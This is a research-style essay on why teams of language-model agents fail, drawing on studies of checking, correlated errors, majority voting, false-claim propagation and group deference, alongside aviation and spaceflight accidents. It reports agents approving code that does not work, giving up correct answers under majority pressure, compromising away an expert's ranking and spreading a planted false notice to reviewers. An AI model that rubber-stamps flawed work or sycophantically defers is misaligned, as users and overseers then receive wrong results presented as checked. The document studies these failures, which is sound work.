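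Either authority alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed the warning systems, one plane would have climbed and the other descended. Without the warning systems, the cargo plane would have stayed level while the jet descended below it.

The investigators named the jet crew's decision to continue descending as an immediate cause, but also found that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The jet's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and the warning system as an additional aid. A near-collision in Japan in January 2001 had already exposed the problem, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a warning to climb. International rules did not clearly require crews to follow the warning system over a controller until after the Überlingen collision.

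On the ground, two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one was resting, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other was working at two stations at once. The main telephone line was out of service for maintenance, so a German controller who saw the danger and tried to call could not get through.

The coder with contradictory instructions about pounds and pence has an easier problem than the jet's crew because it has time to ask which instruction applies, as long as the developer has given it someone to ask.

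## Why do wrong outputs pass through checks?

A team can make one agent clearly responsible for checking the work and still deliver a wrong result. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that ChatDev wrote. The code compiled and the reviewing agents approved it, but no agent had compared it with the rules of chess, and its bugs made it unusable.

### What a check can miss

ChatDev's reviewers checked whether the chess program compiled, which was necessary but only a small part of what the user wanted. Many of the checking agents that Cemri and colleagues observed were similarly superficial. They looked for code that didn't compile or for leftover "TODO" comments, even when their prompts told them to be thorough.

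Sometimes no one checks the output, as when an orchestrator delivers the coder's program without starting the tester. In the shopkeeper's team, the tester did run a test, but the plan it tested against lacked the date format.

A checker can also have the right standard but make the same mistake as the author. Suppose the coder and the tester both receive the shopkeeper's message, which describes the dates ambiguously. If they run on the same model, they may misread it in the same way. The tester would then expect the same wrong totals that the program prints, and a longer test wouldn't reveal the error. The team would need a check that fails in different ways, such as comparing the program's output with last year's accounts.

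MAST's counts show that a team can do well overall and still check badly. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev on the same programming tasks, but 1.56 times as many checking failures. The counts don't show how often a checker used the wrong standard or shared the author's blind spot. Cemri and colleagues recommend checks at several levels, and ChatDev improved when they added one that compared the program with the purpose of the task.

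### How errors accumulate

Suppose five workers, who may be people or agents, each do one part of a job, and each makes an error with probability 0.05. If nobody checks, the probability that at least one error reaches the result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23. With checking, it is

P = 1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

where n is the number of workers, p is the probability that each one errs, and s is the share of errors that survive the check. A checker that catches 80% of errors leaves s = 0.2, which lowers P to about 0.05.

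Now suppose the checker shares 40% of the workers' errors and catches none of those, but still catches 80% of the rest. The fraction of errors it misses is then s = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and P is about 0.12. A developer who tested it only on errors it doesn't share would measure a catch rate of 80%, although its overall rate is 48%.

| Arrangement | Errors that survive | Probability that at least one reaches the result |
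|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0.23 |
| One checker, no shared errors | 20% | 0.05 |
| One checker that shares 40% of errors | 52% | 0.12 |
| Two checkers, no shared errors | 4% | 0.01 |
| Two checkers that both share the same 40% | 42% | 0.10 |

The second checker cuts the risk by about four fifths if the two miss errors independently, but hardly at all if both have the workers' blind spot. More checkers with that blind spot would never bring the risk below about 0.10, because the shared 40% would always get through.

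The 5%, 80% and 40% are illustrative. The model assumes that the workers err independently, that each makes at most one error, and that any surviving error spoils the result. It also assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that the team repairs every error the checker catches. Real repairs sometimes introduce new errors, so the model probably overstates how well checking works.

Errors, like constraints lost at handoffs, may cluster in the same jobs. The wrong parts of a job might then agree with one another, which would make them harder to notice.

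### How often models make the same mistakes

A reviewer is very often the same model as the writer with a different prompt, so both tend to fail on the same work. Developers often overlook this when they estimate a team's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its members, which assumes that agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested and rejected that assumption. It also found that running the second agent on a different model significantly weakened the association between the two agents' failures.

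Different models still share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly from the three wrong answers. Among 349 models in another set, where most questions had ten options, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

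Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and design. A developer who uses the two best models, one to write and one to check, may therefore get less protection than they would expect from using models from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also studied models that grade other models' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

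Later studies also found that different models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

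These figures make some shared blind spot very likely, but they don't directly estimate the 40% in the model above. The researchers asked each language model to answer a question itself, and one that would answer wrongly may still notice the error when it reads someone else's reasoning.

### Programs written separately by people

People share blind spots too. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a simple antimissile program from the same specification, then ran the versions on one million test cases.

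Of the 27 versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson published. In a few cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some students made the same mistake, while others made different mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. The different mistakes matter for agent teams because they show that two checkers can fail together even if they share nothing but the task. The experiment used students and a single small program, so the tenfold excess may not hold elsewhere, but it is strong evidence that people who work separately don't necessarily fail independently.

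### Voting among many agents

Condorcet's jury theorem shows that the majority vote of a large enough group is almost certainly right if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) describe a system that divides a task into small steps, has several language-model agents do each step, and takes the most common answer. They calculate that if each agent errs 5% of the time, a vote among five is wrong about 0.11% of the time. By adding voters when the result is close, up to 13 in all, they claim to reach 3.4 errors per million, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma. They report reaching it in three business applications. Patel, Surendira and their colleagues all work for Lyzr, a company that sells tools for building agents.

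The calculation is sound if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that separate calls to a model err independently. Patel and colleagues justify this by pointing to different random seeds and sampling settings. These change the wording of an answer and sometimes the reasoning behind it, but they don't change what the model learned in training. Another assumption is that when agents err, they rarely agree on the same wrong answer, but evidence from Kim and colleagues contradicts this. Patel and colleagues do use models from different companies, and they consider how correlated errors would affect their result.

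Even a small correlation between agents' errors matters at this level of reliability. If each agent had a 5% error rate, and 1% of its errors came from questions that mislead every agent in the same way, the vote would be wrong at least 500 times per million however many agents took part, which is nearly 150 times the Six Sigma rate.

In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since a user may not know in advance which model is best.

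Voting worked much better in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), where three models returned the hazard codes for chemical substances. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single model, and the other got through because a server error had removed one of the three answers. Two of the models failed on different substances, so a majority was still right. But the test had only seven substances, and one model failed on one and the other on three. By chance alone, their failures would not overlap four times out of seven, so this is weak evidence that their errors are independent in general.

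Voting also needs several answers to the same question, but most teams divide the work instead. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), nobody has yet extended results like Condorcet's to assembly lines, hierarchies or debates.

### How one false claim spreads

Agents that vote can answer separately, but in an assembly line or a star, each agent works from what others have written, so one agent can build on something another made up. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through teams of three or four agents built with six widely used frameworks. In the instructions for each team's first agent, they included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

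In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually accepted the notice, including those with reviewing roles. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. In teams arranged as assembly lines, the notice spread from one agent to the next. In teams arranged as stars, it spread to all the other agents soon after the central agent accepted it.

In the two star-shaped teams, the claim spread to every agent when the central agent received the notice first. When an ordinary worker received it first, the claim affected 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. A central agent can therefore protect the rest of the team from a worker's mistake, but the workers gave little protection against a mistake by the central agent.

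Xie and colleagues explain the spread with a simple model. Each message that contains the claim has a probability β of making its reader accept it. An agent that hears the claim from k colleagues in one round then accepts it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

Xie and colleagues estimated β, the chance that one message persuades an agent, at 0.37 for teams in which everyone reads everyone else. At that rate, four messages would persuade an agent 84% of the time. But all four senders may have taken the claim from the same notice, in which case their messages are only one piece of evidence. The estimate comes from tracking a meaningless codeword, however, and agents may be less willing to pass on a claim they can recognize as false.

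They also calculate that a claim should spread at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where δ is the rate at which agents drop or correct the claim and ρ measures how strongly the team's connections feed back into one another. ρ is 4 for five agents who all read each other and 0 for a one-way assembly line. This test therefore misses the risk in an assembly line, where an early mistake can still reach every later agent.

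The main experiment probably overstates how readily agents accept false claims, because it put the false notice in the first agent's instructions, which developers intend agents to follow. When the researchers sent a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely affected the final result. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the false claim affected the result in 47% of runs.

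Xie and colleagues argue that late corrections are harder because by then the team has built other work on the mistake. On average, a correction at step 2 came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at step 6 came after nearly four. These figures measure how much work the team would have to redo, not whether the agents would resist the correction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns of correlated failures in agent teams, but notes that there is little evidence of them in systems already in use. The experiments show that errors can spread and coincide under test conditions, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

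### Confidence without evidence

An assembly line can also turn an absence of evidence into a definite answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tested five kinds of team on 100 forecasting questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. All the teams used Claude Opus 4.6 and the same tools, with web search turned off. One team was an assembly line of a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster.

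Five teams of agents estimated the probability that the Buffalo Bills would win an American football game by more than 7.5 points. The teams had almost no evidence, and four of them answered 50%. The fifth, organized as an assembly line, answered 25%, and the Bills then won by more than 7.5 points. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain that the assembly line's forecaster had to turn the analysis it received into a number. No agent checked whether the analysis contained any real evidence.

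They chose this question because the teams' answers differed so much, so it isn't typical. Over all 100 questions, the assembly line had the smallest average squared error, at 0.153, while the others ranged from 0.159 to 0.181. Its probabilities also best matched how often the events happened. None of the differences between teams was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The football question shows how unfounded confidence can arise, but it isn't evidence that assembly lines are usually overconfident.

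### The Mars Climate Orbiter

On 23 September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter as it arrived at Mars. The investigation board published its first report that November.

The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to help control its rotation, and each firing slightly changed its course. Software on the ground calculated the effect of the firings and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the software, supplied by the contractor Lockheed Martin, used pound-seconds. A pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators' software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the errors added up over the nine-month flight.

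The specification stated the correct units, but the board found that the developers had not used it properly when they wrote and tested the software. Nobody appeared to have tested the software from end to end against the specification, and it was unclear whether anyone had checked it independently. The software on the spacecraft did the same calculation in the correct units.

Formatting faults made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the navigators saw that the data seemed to underestimate the effect of the firings. They and their colleagues discussed the problem by email but didn't enter it in the formal system for reporting anomalies, which would have required someone to resolve it. The board concluded that the problem had not been followed up.

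In September, the planned altitude for the first close pass over Mars was 226 kilometers. In the week before arrival, the navigators' estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and an hour before arrival they fell to about 110. The spacecraft could survive at 80 kilometers or higher. Managers and engineers discussed a final course correction, but they had not prepared for one and did not make it. The board later calculated that the spacecraft had come within about 57 kilometers of the surface.

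The unit error resembles the date format problem in the shopkeeper's program. A number in pound-seconds looks like any other number, just as 03/04 looks like a valid date whether the day or the month comes first. Unlike the shopkeeper's tester, the navigators had tracking data that gave them an independent view of where the spacecraft was. That check worked, at least in part, but it didn't save the spacecraft because nobody had to act on the disagreement it revealed.

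### Two pilots, and one who doesn't speak up

Airlines rely on one pilot to monitor the other. In 1994, the NTSB published *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 through 1990*, a study of 37 accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. Investigators identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the accidents (84%).

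In more than 80% of the accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. The first officer therefore had to notice the mistake and then tell a superior about it. Many crews also hardly knew each other. Of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the relevant records, 11 happened on the first day the captain and first officer flew together.

The study included only accidents, so it can't show how often monitoring fails. On many other flights, a first officer presumably spoke up and no accident followed. But the study does show that a trained checker with a clear duty and a good view of the work may still let an error pass. As with airline crews, anyone reading an agent team's trace can ask whether the checker missed the error or noticed it and approved the work anyway.

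### When another checker makes people less careful

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding checkers can make an organization less safe. An extra guard may be the one who steals nuclear material. Guards may also do less because they expect their colleagues to do the work, much as the officers on the AWACS may have assumed that someone else would watch the helicopters. And an organization that feels safer may take greater risks.

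In the accumulation model, this relaxation could easily cancel the benefit of a second checker. One checker who catches 80% of errors lets 20% through. Two checkers who each relax enough to catch only 55% also let about 20% through, at twice the cost. Sagan's argument doesn't predict how much people will relax, so it is a reason to measure the effect of a second checker rather than assume there will be none.

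If an agent's prompt says that a reviewer will check its work later, the agent might check less itself, because it was trained on human writing. This could happen even though agents don't get tired or want to finish early, as people do. A developer could test this by deleting the mention of the reviewer from the prompt and running the team again on tasks with known errors.

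## Why do groups settle on a wrong answer when one member has the right one?

In the Colombian law test, 15 models voted without reading one another's answers, and on about one question in seven the majority outvoted a model that was right. Discussion can help, because an agent with the right answer can explain it to the others. But agents can also talk each other out of right answers or fail to mention the one fact that would have settled the question, as people in groups do.

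### 3,211 failed runs

For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues at Virginia Tech ran agent teams 7,300 times on programming tasks and on questions about medicine, finance, ethics and general knowledge. In most runs, three, five or seven agents debated for up to five rounds, stating their confidence each round. If they still disagreed, a moderator agent usually chose the final answer. The teams failed in 3,543 runs, and the researchers studied the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

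Small OpenAI models did most of the labeling, and their labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200 failed runs. For comparison, the researchers also had 500 successful debates labeled. The table shows how many debates contained each kind of error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or a misread question | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
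| Premature consensus (agreeing without checking) | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing (keeping a flawed interpretation after a correction) | 8% | 60% |

On these figures, agents in successful debates made reasoning errors as often as agents in failed ones, but they recovered from them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the prompt for labeling failed debates implied that they had failed, while the prompt for successful ones left out the outcome. A labeler that knows an answer is wrong may be quicker to call the agreement on it premature, much as the anesthesiologists judged care more harshly when they knew the injury was permanent.

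Pitre and colleagues also collected 152 pairs of debates. Each pair covered the same question, with one debate reaching the right answer and the other a wrong one. This time they did not give the labeling model any of the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, and about half of these had reached the right answer. That would make sense if premature consensus mostly preserves the majority's existing answer.

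The fate of the first majority is better evidence, because measuring it only requires comparing answers with the correct one. Leaving out the programming tasks, the first majority was wrong in 61% of debates, and the group recovered in about a third of those. When the first majority was right, the group kept its answer nine times out of ten. Groups overruled a correct minority in 13.5% of all debates and came round to its answer in 5.8%. Correct minorities did much worse in larger teams:

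| Agents | Correct minority prevailed | Group overruled correct minority | Minority's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

Part of the reason is that a lone correct agent is outnumbered two to one in the smallest teams and six to one in the largest. Correct minorities did especially badly on ethics questions, where they prevailed in 1.9% of debates and lost in 28.8%. A moderator could not have relied on the agents' confidence to find the right answer, because it finished near 90 out of 100 whether the debate ended right or wrong. It rose by about 10 points over debates that ended wrong and by about 6 over those that ended right.

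### More evidence helped, but more agents did not

Pitre and colleagues then compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Going from three agents to seven made reasoning errors less common, but groups overruled correct minorities more often, and failures did not fall significantly. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers, but not failures overall.

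Retrieval mostly solves a different problem. When agents have to answer from memory, there may be no correct minority to overrule, because none of them knows the answer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a related argument by Ao and colleagues (2026), that most comparisons of team designs change what agents know as well as how they are organized, which makes it impossible to tell whether the organization caused any gain.

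The agents ran mostly on small open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They exchanged answers to questions but did not build anything through shared files, which many working teams do. Most configurations were tested on only about 100 questions, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest effect.

### Agents that give up correct answers

The overruled minorities may have kept their answers and lost the vote, or they may have changed their minds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) examined this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, using ten different groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took a majority vote before the agents saw each other's answers and another after two rounds of discussion.

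On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. It lowered accuracy for seven groups on exam questions from many subjects, but for only four on school mathematics. The largest drop across all three kinds of question was from 40% to 28%. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. Discussion may have worked better on mathematics because an agent can check each step of another agent's argument, which is harder to do on common-sense questions.

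Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A correct agent was most likely to give up its answer when no other agent shared it. This is only a correlation. Questions that divide a group tend to be hard, so a lone agent may also have been less sure of its answer. Deferring to other agents can also help. On the exam questions, Mistral-7B alone was right 34% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 83%, so Mistral-7B would gain by copying GPT-4o-mini's answers. But when two Mistral agents joined one GPT-4o-mini agent, the group's accuracy fell from 66% before discussion to 59% after it.

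Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. Switches from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they became more common. In a study of a related problem in human groups, *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid group members for choosing the best candidate when each member knew different facts about the candidates. The groups still chose the best one less often than they would have by guessing.

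### Facts that only one member knows

That experiment was a version of one by Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students read about candidates for student body president, then met in groups to choose one. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that each member had a misleading selection, fewer than a quarter did.

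Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a simplified example in which a group of three chooses between two candidates. Candidate A has four strengths and candidate B has three. All three members know B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's, one that they all know and one that nobody else knows. To every member, B looks better by three to two. The group can discover that A is better only if each member mentions the strength that nobody else knows.

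Even when no one defers to anyone else, a fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up than a fact that several know. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that four members know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias, since people tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer.

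Later research largely supports this. *Consilience* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups discussed far more shared than unshared information and were less likely to find the right answer when the facts were divided among members. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) studied three-person groups working out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. *Shared Information Bias*, a University of Kansas textbook chapter, adds that the bias is stronger when members want to decide quickly.

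Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave agents 65 tasks of this kind in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. Only one agent knows that the river is nearly as high as the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water into the river. The remaining two each know half of the reason the tunnel to East Town is unsafe. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

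Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested groups of people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The agents reasoned better than people when they had all the facts, but they were worse at putting those facts together. Discussion closed about half the gap for people and less than a third for agents.

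Li and colleagues tested whether the agents were failing to share the facts or failing to use them by putting everything each agent knew into its first message. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything worked much less well, with 46.7% accuracy on the three tasks in the table. Sharing everything is easy when each agent has only a handful of facts, but an agent that has read thousands of pages has to choose what to mention.

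A short routine achieved most of the same gain without telling the agents that they knew different things. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two important facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 teams reached 80% this way.

Asking one agent to argue against the group raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams from 23% to 49% but lowered that of Gemini-2.5-Flash teams from 89% to 31%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the tasks. Without any dissenter or routine, Gemini-2.5-Flash teams scored 89% on a set of three tasks and 17% on the set of 18.

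### Teams that know who the expert is

Even when one agent has all the relevant knowledge and the others know that it does, they may not follow its advice. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked teams of four agents to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. One agent received expert notes on every item. Each team's score was the total number of places its items were from their positions in the experts' ranking, so lower was better.

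| Task | Expert alone | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Sea | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion itself was not the problem. The researchers had told agents in the mixed teams to adopt the expert's whole ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. In one conversation, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, but another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on the Moon task. Compromising also protected teams when one agent tried to sabotage the ranking, because they averaged out its bad advice.

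The paper's headline result is a shortfall of up to 41.1% on sets of exam-style questions. That shortfall is relative to an imaginary team that is right whenever any of its four members is right, not to the real team's best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the imaginary team would score 47.5%. The real team scored 28%, and its best member, GPT-5, scored 29%. On four of the five question sets, teams came within two percentage points of their best member. When Pappu and colleagues told the teams which agent was most likely to be right on each question, the teams beat their best member on four sets.

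Teams may have lost more on the survival tasks because members can compromise on a ranking but not on a choice between options A and C. The survival tasks were also run with older, weaker models, which could explain some of the difference.

Pappu and colleagues contrast their agent teams with human teams, which performed as well as a known expert in earlier studies. But they did not test any people themselves, and human groups under pressure don't always listen to their experts.

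### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature at the coldest launch so far. After that launch, they had found serious signs of hot gas leaking past a seal.

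The Rogers Commission's investigation of the Challenger accident reconstructed the teleconference between Thiokol in Utah and NASA centers in Alabama and Florida. NASA managers challenged Thiokol's advice to delay the launch, and one said he was appalled by it. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior manager then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided in favor of launching, and they did not poll the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended the launch, and the engineers in Utah said nothing. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

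When the group compared launch temperatures, it also overlooked available data on flights without seal damage. One flight with damaged seals had launched at 75°F, so cold did not seem decisive. The Commission later included the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights below 66°F, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position under pressure from NASA, a major customer they wanted to accommodate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had come to treat seal damage as acceptable because shuttles kept returning safely, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Both organizations also expected engineers to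 support technical recommendations with numbers. The engineers had a few observations and a strong worry, which made a weak case by standards they shared.

If the Commission was right, the same people might have listened to the engineers under less pressure to launch. On Vaughan's account, they could have dismissed the warning even without a deadline. Her explanation is more worrying for agent teams, because they could apply a bad standard of evidence even with no customer to please.

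### The Tenerife cockpit

On 27 March 1977, KLM and Pan Am Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain was a senior instructor who trained the airline's 747 pilots.

When the captain first began to open the throttles, his first officer pointed out that they did not yet have clearance. He stopped and told the first officer to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off. As the first officer read the route back, the captain began the takeoff, and this time the first officer did not object. The controller told them to stand by, but a simultaneous call from the Pan Am crew partly blocked the message.

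A moment later, the KLM crew could hear the Pan Am crew say they would report when they had left the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was still on the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was clear, and neither of the others pressed the point. The planes collided about 13 seconds later.

Spanish investigators found that the captain had taken off without clearance, and suggested that his prestige had made it hard for the others to imagine he could be so wrong. The crew was also close to the legal limit on its working hours. The Dutch authorities put more weight on misunderstandings between the crew and the tower. The engineer's question is on the cockpit recording, but he died in the crash, so investigators couldn't ask him why he dropped it. The accident later helped persuade airlines to train crews to speak up.

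### What makes an agent give way?

Rank, careers and schedules put pressure on the people in both accidents. An agent has no career, and any rank it has is a line in a prompt or a rule about who decides. Yet the agents studied by Wynn and colleagues often gave up correct answers and deferred to agents of equal status. An agent that defers usually states the wrong answer as its own, whereas Boisjoly fell silent but still believed the launch was a mistake.

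Researchers have proposed several explanations, but they have tested them unevenly:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Tested by changing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents don't mention what they alone know | Teams usually succeed once every agent's facts are in the discussion | Yes, by Li and colleagues |
| Training toward agreeableness | Agents compromise even when told to follow an expert | No |
| Majority cues | Correct agents give up more often when they are alone | Not separately from repetition |
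| Repetition in the context | Each extra message with a false claim gives an agent another chance to accept it | Not separately from majority cues |

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may favor answers that agree with them. Pappu and colleagues suspect that this training makes agents too ready to compromise, but acknowledge they haven't shown it. They suggest comparing models with versions that have not had this training. The payoff prompt used by Wynn and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because an instruction may not override a habit acquired in training. Sycophancy, or agreeing in order to please, was one of the rarest labels in the Virginia Tech study, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a trace doesn't show why an agent agreed.

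The effect of a majority is hard to separate from the effect of repetition, because when three agents give the same wrong answer, that answer also appears in the context three times. A developer could compare this setup with one where a single agent states the answer three times. If repetition is the main cause, the two setups should mislead another agent about equally often. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 teams did worse after 20 rounds (13%) than after 15 (23%). The difference is within the margin of error, though it would be consistent with repetition being harmful.

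## Do agent teams fail more than a single agent, and do better models close the gap?

An agent working alone can't give in to a majority or miss a fact that a colleague left out, but it can still get the task wrong. Attributing a team's failure to teamwork therefore requires a single-agent baseline to test whether one agent would have succeeded at the same task.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

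For a fair comparison, the single agent and the team should have the same model and tools. Otherwise the comparison partly measures which model is better or how much web search helps. They should also have the same computing budget, because a team of three usually generates far more text than one agent.

A team of agents can do better than one attempt by a single agent and still be a poor use of the computing budget. Suppose a team succeeds on 60% of tasks and a single agent on 40%, but the team uses three times as much computing. The single agent could make three attempts with the same budget. If the attempts were independent and a test reliably picked out a correct one, it would succeed on 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, of tasks. That figure is optimistic, since attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same tasks and many tasks have no such test.

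A budget can also be measured in time. Three agents working in parallel may finish long before a single agent would, and a comparison based only on tokens leaves out that advantage.

Comparing overall failure rates shows only the net effect of teamwork. If a single agent fails 50 of 100 tasks and a team fails 60, teamwork may have caused 10 new failures and prevented none, or caused 30 and prevented 20. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare results task by task, and repeat each task several times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

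Sometimes a team has no fair single-agent baseline. In the scenarios that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents worked for different clients and held private documents. A single agent with all the documents would have avoided many of the failures, but the clients could not have used it without giving up their privacy.

### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest comparisons. It tested one agent against four kinds of team, most with three working agents. In independent teams, the agents have no contact and the system combines their outputs at the end. In centralized teams, the agents communicate only with a central agent. Hybrid teams also have a central agent, but the other agents can write to one another too. In decentralized teams, the agents debate as equals.

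The first version covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations (9 × 5 × 4). The current version adds two benchmarks with eight models, bringing the total to 260. The table gives average success rates on the original four benchmarks. Figures marked "about" come from the percentage changes Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
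|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

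Teams gained most on work that divides easily. On a financial question, one agent can study a company's revenue, another its costs and a third its competitors, and an orchestrator can then combine the findings. PlanCraft's tasks don't divide like this, because every step uses up materials and so changes which steps are possible next. All four kinds of team did much worse than a single agent on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), so how well a task divides seems to matter more than how complex it is.

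The two added benchmarks, which involve fixing software and working at a command line, provide weaker evidence. Each used only 20 tasks, so a typical success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

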